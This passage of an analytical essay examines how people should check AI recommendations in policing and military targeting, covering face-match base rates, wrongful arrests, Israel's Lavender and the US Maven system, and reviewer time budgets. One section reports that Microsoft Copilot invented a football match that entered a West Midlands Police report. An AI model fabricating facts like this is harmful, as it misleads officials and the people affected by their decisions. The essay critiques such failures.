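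### What people in nine countries accept

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. Three were not lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

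In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones and gave the autonomous defence system the least support. Average support for that system was still above the midpoint of 4 everywhere except the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to support the system, but this objection had little to do with their support for military AI overall. The best predictor of overall support was whether people thought AI was good for society.

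The public thus seems to care most about who performs the final act, and to be fairly relaxed about software that finds targets or suggests attacks. But the questions did not mention how often the software was wrong or how long the person had to decide, so the answers do not show whether people would accept an officer who approves each suggestion in seconds. The survey also left out Ukraine and Israel and did not ask about policing. Support at home is a reason for a government to think it may use such systems, but it carries little moral weight for the people living next to the target.

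### A test for sorting judgements

An organisation can sort its own judgements by asking four questions about each decision:

1. Which parts have answers that later facts could prove wrong? Test people and software on those parts under realistic conditions, and give each part to whichever does less harm through its mistakes. A person should do the others.
2. Where does the software already contain a weighing, such as a threshold or a ranking? Someone with the authority to make that trade-off should set it, and should be able to change it.
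3. Which options are missing? The person who chooses must be able to add them, including the option of doing nothing.
4. What can nobody undo? A person should have the last chance to stop it, with up-to-date information. If there is no time for that, a person must set strict limits in advance.

Suppose the robbery unit's software matches a shop-camera frame to a man's custody photograph. The unit can measure the software's errors, because whether the two pictures show the same person is a matter of fact, so it can leave the searching to the software. Setting the minimum score for a match is partly a value judgement, because a lower score catches more robbers but brings more innocent men under suspicion. The technical lead can work out how many, but the assistant chief should decide how many are acceptable. The list of matches doesn't include the possibility that the robber is someone else,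 or the option of inviting the man for an interview instead of arresting him. The sergeant should judge whether the evidence justifies an arrest. The man's guilt, if it is later established, will not show that the sergeant had good enough grounds to arrest him. The sergeant must also be free to refuse to arrest him, because a night in a cell cannot be undone if he is innocent.

For the workshop, software can identify the building and estimate the deaths if it has proved better at this than the army's analysts. A general sets any casualty cut-off, which determines only who must approve the attack. The staff add the options of striking when the bakery is empty, blocking the road that the tanks use, and leaving the workshop alone. The commander judges whether the expected harm is excessive and records her reasons, and the policy adviser considers whether the army should strike at all. Someone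 watching live video can call off the attack until the bomb is released. The first question, whether the software does better than the analysts, will probably cause the most trouble, because an army that does not count the civilians killed in its earlier strikes cannot know which of the two predicts those deaths better.

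## Checking a recommendation against independent evidence: policing

A police force can count its software's mistakes more easily than an army can, because officers can usually find out who someone is. But an officer can't judge from an error count alone how likely an alert is to be right, because that also depends on how many wanted people were in the crowd. Before arresting someone, she also needs to know whether anything besides the person's face connects them with the crime.

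Police match faces in two ways. In live facial recognition, cameras scan people as they walk past, and software compares each face with a watchlist. In a retrospective search, a detective compares a picture from a past crime with a database, as the robbery unit does.

### What a false-alert rate means in a crowd

Suppose cameras outside a station scan 50,000 people in a day, five of whom are on the watchlist. The software detects 90 per cent of people on the watchlist, so it produces 4.5 true alerts on average (5 × 0.9). It also flags one in 10,000 of the other passers-by, which adds about five false alerts (49,995 ÷ 10,000). About 47 per cent of alerts are then correct (4.5 ÷ 9.5). If the software flags one in 1,000 of the other passers-by instead, it produces about 50 false alerts, and only about 8 per cent of alerts are correct.

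More than half of the software's alerts here point to the wrong person, even though it wrongly flags only one face in 10,000. This is because the base rate (how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined) is also only one in 10,000 in this crowd. If 50 wanted people had walked past instead of five, the same software would have produced 45 true alerts and five false ones, and 90 per cent of its alerts would have been right. A supplier therefore cannot say how far to trust an alert without knowing where the force will put its cameras.

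In a retrospective search, the size of the database also affects how many matches are right. Suppose it holds a million photographs, and on average one innocent person in it looks enough like the robber to pass the minimum score. The robber is in the database half the time, and the software finds him in 90 per cent of those cases. Each search then returns an average of 0.45 true matches and one false match, so 31 per cent of matches are right. Adding another million photographs would make the robber more likely to be in the database, but would also roughly double the number of lookalikes.

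British police need reasonable grounds for suspicion before they arrest someone, and American police need probable cause. The law does not define either standard as a percentage. Officers in both countries may ask a man who he is without meeting either standard. A 47 per cent chance that he is wanted is a good reason to ask, but officers should not arrest him on that chance alone if his answer could settle the matter in two minutes.

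### What London officers did with 42 alerts

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, let two University of Essex researchers observe six of its early trials of live facial recognition. Their report, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), describes what happened to 42 alerts. Officers compared the pictures and rejected 16 as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

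The press reported that the system was 81 per cent inaccurate. This figure counts all 34 unconfirmed alerts as errors, although nobody identified the 16 people whose alerts were rejected or the four whom officers lost. Even so, 64 per cent of the people officers stopped were the wrong person.

*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported that the Met criticised the findings. The Met preferred to count mistakes as a share of all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. The station example shows how both sides could be right, since a large majority of alerts can be false even at that error rate. The share of alerts that are false is more useful to someone officers have just stopped.

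### Why a second look at the same photograph adds little

The London officers had compared the pictures before they stopped anyone, but most of the people they stopped were still innocent. The software flags an innocent man because his face resembles the wanted man's, so an officer who compares the same two pictures will probably see the resemblance too.

In the station example, suppose an officer's second look rules out one of the five false alerts and none of the true ones. That leaves 4.5 true alerts and four false ones, so the chance that an alert is right rises only from 47 to 53 per cent. Now suppose she instead uses a check that doesn't depend on the man's appearance, such as a fingerprint scan, and that it clears 19 out of 20 innocent people. That leaves an average of 0.25 false alerts, and the chance rises to 95 per cent.

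Evidence is independent of a face match if it is no more likely to implicate an innocent man who looks like the culprit than one who does not. Phone records, a number plate or stolen goods in the suspect's flat would all qualify. A tattoo can qualify even if it appears in the same footage, because the software compared only faces. A match from a second face-matching program is not independent, and neither is the confirmation by a second officer that EU law requires for some biometric searches.

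The least obvious failure is to treat a photo line-up as an independent check on a face match. The witness looks for the face most like the robber's, and the suspect is in the line-up only because the software rated his face as similar to the robber's. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a face match and a photo line-up, and the person who picked him out had seen only the shop's video of the theft. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone on a match alone or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

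Independent evidence must also narrow down who could have committed the crime. The suspect may live in the city where the robbery happened, but so do a million other people. A detective who looks only for such facts will always find some, so she should also look for evidence that could clear him, starting with where he was during the robbery.

### Arrests that nobody corroborated

Williams's arrest was an early case in a series linked to facial recognition. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen such wrongful arrests in recent years. There may well be others, since suspects can complain about a face match only if they learn about it.

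Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued the detective, and in November 2026 a federal judge allowed the case to continue, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether Osorio's allegations are true.

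Osorio's complaint says the Florence police already had a policy that a match was only a lead. Something similar seems to have happened in Reno, Nevada, where an officer arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's software matched him with a man the casino had banned. According to a complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none.

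A rule is a weak safeguard if officers can break it without anyone noticing until a lawsuit. It would be stronger if someone had to see the corroborating evidence before the arrest. In the United States, a judge could often do this, because police need a warrant for many arrests and searches, but the judge has to know about the match. In Osorio's case, the court saw "good reason" to think nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified his suspect.

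A murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, raises the same problem. A surveillance camera picture was too unclear for police to identify anyone. According to the ACLU of Ohio, a civil liberties group, a facial recognition search then returned "multiple photos of multiple people", and police applied for a warrant to search the home of one of them, Mr Tolbert, without telling the judge about the software. They found evidence there and charged him with murder. The trial judge excluded the evidence because the warrant was invalid, and prosecutors appealed.

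Even if the police had the right man, that would not make the warrant valid, because otherwise any search that found something could be justified afterwards. The group's summary of its brief, *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), compares a face match with a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough by itself for probable cause. The comparison somewhat understates the value of good software, because a police force can measure the software's error rate but not an anonymous caller's. But that rate has to come from images of similar quality, and a detective with an unusually poor image may have no such figure. In *State v. Tolbert*, the brief that the group wrote jointly with a national association of defence lawyers, Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues add that automation bias often compromises human review of the results, so having a colleague confirm the match would not help much.

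Some of these arrests happened far from the crime. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected Angela Lipps, aged 50, and in July 2025 US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she spent months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. The police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software.

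*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) links a string of wrongful arrests, including one in Jacksonville that cost a man $45,000, to a lack of investigative rigour as well as to faulty use of face recognition. This partly supports the defence that detectives are at fault in all these cases, but the software makes it easier for them to be careless. A detective without it has to find a suspect through witnesses, receipts or phone records, and so already has some evidence when a name emerges. When the software supplies the name first, the detective must decide to look for such evidence afterwards.

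Rules on corroboration are spreading. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) publishes a policy for local police under which face recognition alone does not establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of matches in arrest warrants. Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, would go further and regulate the technology through a special warrant. This would involve an outsider before police have a suspect to become attached to, but it would also slow the many searches that lead to no arrest.

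### The police case, and how far the figures support it

British police now report much better results than those of the early trials. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), live facial recognition led to 962 arrests in London between September 2024 and September 2025. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspected rapists. In total, the Met had used the technology to make over 1,400 arrests, and more than 1,000 of those people had been charged or cautioned.

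The cameras scanned over three million faces that year and raised ten false alerts. According to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke briefly to the other six and arrested none. At that rate of about one false alert per 300,000 faces, the station example would produce about 0.17 false alerts and 4.5 true ones, so 96 per cent of alerts would be right. South West Londoner, a local news site, found in deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. The 2020 figure is based on only eight alerts, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

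The base-rate objection is therefore now much weaker against the Met's live system, at least with its present settings and watchlists. An alert from it is probably better evidence of who someone is than a stranger's description. This does not make American retrospective searches any safer, because matching a blurred frame against a database of millions is much harder than matching a clear image against a short list.

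Some British figures are less reliable than others. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after 61 correct alerts from 180,000 faces. Even if one alert in 20 were false in the long run, the system would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting 61 right in a row.

Counting false alerts also does not measure how many wanted people the software missed. A force can reduce false alerts by requiring a higher match score, but the software will then miss more wanted people. Measuring how many it misses requires sending known faces past the cameras, as the National Physical Laboratory did with the Met's software in 2022. At one common setting, the software detected 89 per cent of the people it should have. It flagged about one innocent passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist had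 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 when it had 1,000. A force that adds names to its watchlist should therefore expect more false alerts from the same cameras.

Arrest totals also depend on who walks past the cameras. During a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, over 470,000 people passed and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 to scan more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. No comparison shows how many of the people arrested in Croydon the police would have found anyway, or what the same officers might have achieved doing other work. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people the cameras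 flag are not the serious wanted criminals the police talk about.

Eight of the ten people whom the Met's cameras falsely flagged were black. The Met wrote in its annual report that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on the racial makeup of the crowd. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5 per cent of the time if half of the people scanned were black, but only about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were. A watchlist with many black faces on it could also cause the imbalance without any fault in the software, though the effect on the people stopped would be the same.

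A low error rate does not protect the few people the software misidentifies if officers stop checking its matches. In 2024 officers held Shaun Thompson, a London community worker, for 30 minutes after a false facial recognition alert. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. Those documents were independent evidence that should have ended the matter, but the officers seem to have trusted the match more. Thompson challenged the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology in court and lost. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, its commissioner presents the 2026 judgment as confirmation that the force is acting lawfully, but the judgment does not make it reasonable to hold a man who has just proved who he is.

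### The football match that never took place

An officer can compare the two pictures in a face match, but a sentence written by an AI assistant may come with nothing to check it against. The sentence can also enter a police assessment without anyone seeing it as a recommendation.

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police had to assess the risks of a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force advised a safety advisory group, a local body that considers public safety at events, and preferred to exclude the visiting fans. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa not to give those fans tickets. After public criticism, the group asked the police for a written report so that it could reconsider the question on 24 October.

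The report listed Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in Britain as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. The chief constable told inspectors and Members of Parliament (MPs) that the force had not used AI for the report. But another interviewee told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", according to the chief inspector of constabulary's letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The chief constable later admitted in a letter to MPs that the claim came from Copilot (Computing, *West Midlands police admit AI error*).

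The sequence of events casts doubt on Computing's headline, which puts the AI error "behind" the ban. The group gave its advice on 16 October after an oral briefing that did not mention West Ham, and the invented match appeared eight days later. However, Cooke thinks the commanders would already have had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation, though he does not say when anyone ran the search.

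The invented match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke lists, and he attributes none of the others to AI. The report said 5,000 officers were on the streets of Amsterdam for an earlier Maccabi match, but Dutch commanders told his inspectors they had deployed 1,200. It also said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river, when someone had actually thrown one Maccabi fan into a canal. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part.

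A quick look at West Ham's results would have exposed the Copilot error, because the club played Olympiacos that evening. The force had an intelligence unit for such checks, but some of the material never went through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The force had also spoken only to Dutch police, although Maccabi had played in other countries more recently. Several officers approved the report, but approvals from people who share an expectation and a set of notes are not independent checks.

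The home secretary said she had no confidence in the chief constable (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief*, 2026). By September 2026 he had left the post, and the police complaints body was investigating him and three others for gross misconduct. The force has also barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate's final report recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks around AI-assisted intelligence, and that members of safety advisory groups declare when they have used AI and have a person verify its output. It does not ask other forces to adopt the same ban.

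This seems more realistic than a ban, given that the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announced a national centre to help forces adopt Copilot. But "verify" would have to mean that someone finds the claim in a source that does not depend on the assistant, rather than just rereading the sentence and finding it plausible, as the West Midlands officers presumably did.

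### An order for the checks

An officer can save time by starting with the checks that take minutes, since any of them may end the matter:

1. Find the source. For a face match, this means the original frame and every candidate that the search returned, since a list of several men shows that most of them must be innocent. For a sentence from an AI assistant, it means the document that the claim came from. If nobody can find one, leave the sentence out.
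2. Check the age of the data. A custody photograph may be 12 years old, and a court may have withdrawn the warrant that put someone on the watchlist.
3. Ask for the base rate. The officer needs to know how many of the force's earlier matches, from pictures of similar quality, turned out to be right. If the force has not counted, she should assume that a match could easily be wrong.
4. Look for independent corroboration. There should be at least one fact against the suspect that his resemblance to the culprit cannot explain, and someone should have tried to establish where he was at the time.
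5. Weigh the cost of waiting. A man suspected of cheque fraud whose address the police know can usually wait a week while a detective calls the bank. If an alert identifies someone wanted for a stabbing, officers may have to stop him at once and check his identity on the spot. Urgency can justify that stop, but it does not make the match any more accurate. Waiting can also be the mistake when software reports a low risk, for example if Spanish police rely on a VioGén score, which rates the danger of repeated domestic violence, and leave a woman without protection.

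## Fitting the flow of recommendations to the time people have: military targeting

A detective can usually spend an afternoon checking one doubtful face match, but an officer in a targeting headquarters may get hundreds of recommendations a day. Knowing how to check them doesn't help if she has no time to do it. The time she has for each one depends on how many arrive, how many people review them and how long those people work, and her superiors can change all three.

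### From detection to approval

Armies divide targeting into stages. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes exercises in which soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps find possible targets, identify and locate them, and discard those they may not lawfully attack. They then rank the rest by priority, assign each target to a unit, and fire once the chain of command has approved the strike. Analysts examine the damage afterwards. Nadibaidze and colleagues list similar stages and note that armed forces can use decision support in every one.

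The time available for targeting can range from days to minutes. American planners need 72 hours to prepare a day's air missions, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who think AI could shorten that. A rocket launcher that has just fired may be gone in minutes, which leaves people far less time to decide whether to strike it.

Much of the time that software saves is clerical. Before the US military had its Maven Smart System, analysts might consult several unconnected systems and carry printouts between them, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If we take his figures literally, 20 analysts working eight-hour days did less than five hours of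 analysis a day between them. If software cut the gathering to half their time, they would have 80 hours for analysis, about 17 times as much. They could then handle ten times as many targets and still spend longer analysing each one than before, but with a hundred times as many, each would get about a sixth of the analysis time it used to.

Software can also report a detection to a commander during an operation. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.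 The US military rejected his claim. The software had found a real vehicle, but the commander still needed to know who was in it and presumably had very little time to find out.

### Gospel and Lavender

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's systems comes from journalists and their unnamed sources. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people. Abraham (2024) made the second system public in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of a militant's characteristics they had, and its list at one point held as many as 37,000 people, according to the summary in Fortune (2024).

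In the early stages of the war, the army let officers adopt these lists without examining the raw intelligence or thoroughly checking why the software had chosen someone. One source, quoted in an excerpt in Longreads (2024), normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The source said staff were often no more than a "rubber stamp".

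The officers reportedly knew Lavender was only about 90 per cent accurate. If that means nine names in ten were right, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking that each target was male would remove the women among them but leave every man the software had confused with somebody else. If the account is true, the officer's approval was therefore close to nominal control.

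In its response to the *Guardian*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it contained a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. The IDF said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one, that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures required a separate assessment of expected civilian harm.

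Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two sides and discusses an account by Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, in which lawyers and senior officers later review the AI's preliminary output in a "target room". Some of this is compatible with the 20 seconds. Abraham's sources said they hurried because the list was long and most people on it were unimportant, so lawyers may have reviewed a senior commander's name but not a junior fighter's. A directive also describes what analysts should do, while the source was describing what one person did. But the scores contradict the denial that the army tried to predict who was a militant. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts, and outsiders have not seen the logs that would show how long the reviews took.

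Later reporting has mostly supported the critics without settling the matter. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) describes target officers who apparently accepted a probability of 80 per cent. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told *Middle East Eye* that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the reported haste probably came from a mix of automation bias and pressure on staff. It adds that the same processing power could in theory help analysts build a more rigorous picture of each target.

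Apparently, not everyone involved shared that aim. A passage of Abraham's article reprinted by Green Social Thought quotes a book by the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, who wanted a machine to remove the "human bottleneck" in both finding targets and approving them. Slowness in finding targets is a nuisance to an army, but the approval step may be the only point at which somebody stops to think. Ben Daniel (2026) goes further in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that the process made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On that view, the hurried approvals served a purpose because each one left a record that a person had decided.

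### The Maven Smart System

Maven is better documented. It combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. The user can select the box, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order an attack from the same screen.

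Analysts are supposed to confirm the software's labels, and Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, has promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The think tank CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement. That conclusion holds only if analysts have time to disagree with a label. Neither Cooper's promise nor the CSIS explainer specifies how much time they get.

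The claim that 20 people with Maven did the work of 2,000 comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, on ranges with no displaced families. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell but gives no error rates for either, and a general who championed the project judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. The comparison is good evidence that the software saves labour, but weak evidence of how well 20 people can make the judgements that 2,000 used to make.

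The army's leaders then hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Vision of Humanity calculates that this is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work equally and never paused, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The pace of the war with Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a total of 5,500 by 11 March, or about 460 a day. Israel had by then carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That fits an estimate in Al-Monitor (2026) that the campaign settled at between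 300 and 500 a day.

Maven was using Anthropic's model Claude at the time, although the Pentagon had just banned the company's technology, according to a *Washington Post* report carried in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). During the planning, the two systems together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder, citing the *Guardian*, reports that Palantir's software also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. If so, an officer could receive both a target and the legal case for striking it from the same system. These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, and in early March the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

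Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, has since appeared in Maven too. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, swore in a court filing that Maven had enabled US forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and he praised the efficiency that Grok made possible. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) write in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that Grok generated those targets. Stanley does not say this in the statement as quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*.

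These figures don't show how long anyone spent on a target, because the Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the targets or how many recommendations they rejected. Staff may have examined many of the first thousand targets in the weeks before the war, when they had more time. But information can go out of date between an early review and the strike, as seems to have happened with the school at Minab.

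### Somalia before and after Maven

It is hard to measure whether faster targeting kills more civilians. Shabibi tried to do so for Somalia, which Maven reached in December 2017, using records from Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
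|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. But the change from one in seven to one in five is weak evidence that each strike had become more dangerous, because with so few strikes, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in four.

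Looser rules could explain much of the rise. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". American forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would harm no civilians. The administration relaxed those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Bot Mutiny notes that Shabibi's article lists these changes and a greater use of contractors as other factors.

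The timing supports the same conclusion. Airwars counted 19 strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse. If the two sets of figures are consistent, about 45 of the 64 strikes "before Maven" were in the other 12 months of that period, nearly all of them in 2017. The yearly rate therefore more than doubled before Maven arrived, then rose again to about 77. Later years also suggest that policy matters a great deal. Common Dreams cites a count of 63 strikes in 2019 but only 51 in President Biden's four years, when Maven was spreading through the US military.

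Maven may still have contributed, because looser rules lead to more strikes only if someone finds the targets, which was Maven's purpose. Nobody outside the military can separate the two effects, and the military may not be able to either. A spokesperson told Airwars (2026) that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Even the number of deaths is disputed. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020).

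Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm, still holds. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but its reply, as reported, gave no figures. The software of 2026 is far more capable than the version used in Somalia, so these data can't show what effect it has now. To find out, an army would have to record which strikes used AI and how long people spent reviewing each one.

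### A time budget

Suppose a headquarters gets 1,000 recommendations a day, and a proper review of each takes 30 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours, but twenty reviewers with eight useful hours each have only 160. That leaves 9.6 minutes per recommendation, less than a third of the time a proper review takes.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review a day's 1,000 recommendations in under six hours, so 20 reviewers would have no need to work that fast. If a headquarters reports reviews of 20 seconds, either very few people are doing them or somebody has decided that the targets don't deserve more time.

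The daily average can also hide busy periods. If 400 of the recommendations arrive in two hours, 20 reviewers can properly examine only 80 of them in that time. An army should make this calculation for its busiest hours as well as for the whole day.

If the headquarters caps the flow at what its staff can review, it can accept 320 recommendations a day (160 hours ÷ 0.5 hours per review). The other 680 must lapse unless somebody reviews them later, because a recommendation that goes through when its time runs out has had no review. Woodcock and Dorsey defend this kind of friction because it gives people room to verify and doubt. They also warn that once a fast tempo becomes normal, it may change what counts as a feasible precaution, and an army could then use the speed it chose to excuse its poor checks.

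The drawback is that some of the 680 unreviewed recommendations will be real targets. If one is a launcher that fires on a town that evening, people may die because of the cap. The software may also select the 320 that reviewers see, usually by ranking them, so the commander has to know what it ranks highly. If a commander can lift the cap with a phone call, it will probably be lifted in the first week that goes badly.

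The headquarters could **add reviewers**. It would need 63 people to give each of the 1,000 recommendations half an hour (500 hours ÷ 8-hour shifts = 62.5). An army that has replaced 2,000 staff with 20 should be able to add 43 more. The pace in Iran also looks more manageable with enough reviewers. If they rejected one recommendation in five, they would have to examine 425 a day to approve 340, which would take 27 people at half an hour each. Even if three people separately checked every target, the army would need only about 80.

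Reviewers who know the area, the weapons and the law are scarce, however, and an army that appoints anyone available will get more signatures without getting better judgement. More staff also can't help with a target that will move in ten minutes. For such targets, the commander needs to set tight limits on what anyone may attack at short notice, and has to accept that some targets will escape.

One solution is to sort recommendations by risk, since a tank in an empty field needs less checking than a man in a block of flats. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 recommendations are of the first kind and get four minutes each, while the other 200 get the full half hour. The 20 reviewers can manage the total of about 153 hours (53 + 100). This is the cheapest solution, and reviewers spend the most time on each case where a mistake would probably kill the most people.

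Sorting recommendations by risk requires knowing which ones are risky before anyone has reviewed them. The warehouse with the 40 displaced families would have looked low-risk on the nine-week-old image and got four minutes of review. A confidence score is a poor way to sort because wrong recommendations can score highly. Better criteria are the age of the latest image, whether people could be living in the building, and whether the target is a person, since a clerk can establish most of these without relying on the recommendation.

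A cap seems the right place to start, because it is the only one of these measures that keeps a recommendation from becoming a strike when nobody has time to review it. A headquarters can then add reviewers to raise the cap, and sort recommendations to make better use of the reviewers' time. A headquarters defending a town against incoming rockets may reasonably set a higher cap and accept shorter reviews than one working through a list of suspected fighters.

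If the headquarters sorts recommendations by risk, it should pick ten a day at random from the low-risk pile and give each the full half-hour review instead of four minutes. That adds a little over four hours of work, which still fits within the 160 hours available. If reviewers keep finding families in those buildings, the pile was not low-risk, and the four-minute reviews have to stop until someone re-sorts it.

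## Judging how far people over-trust or distrust AI advice under pressure

Giving a reviewer half an hour per recommendation does little good if she spends it agreeing with the software or has already decided to ignore it. People have died both from too much trust in the machine, called automation bias, and from too little, called algorithm aversion. Critics of military AI worry mostly about automation bias, but some recent experiments on soldiers point to algorithm aversion.

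### One crew that ignored the machine and two that believed it

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation gave a slightly different account, in which the system's recorded data showed the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while sailors reported that it was descending and had sent a military one. On that account, the crew's mistake came less from distrusting the system than from failing to take in what it showed.

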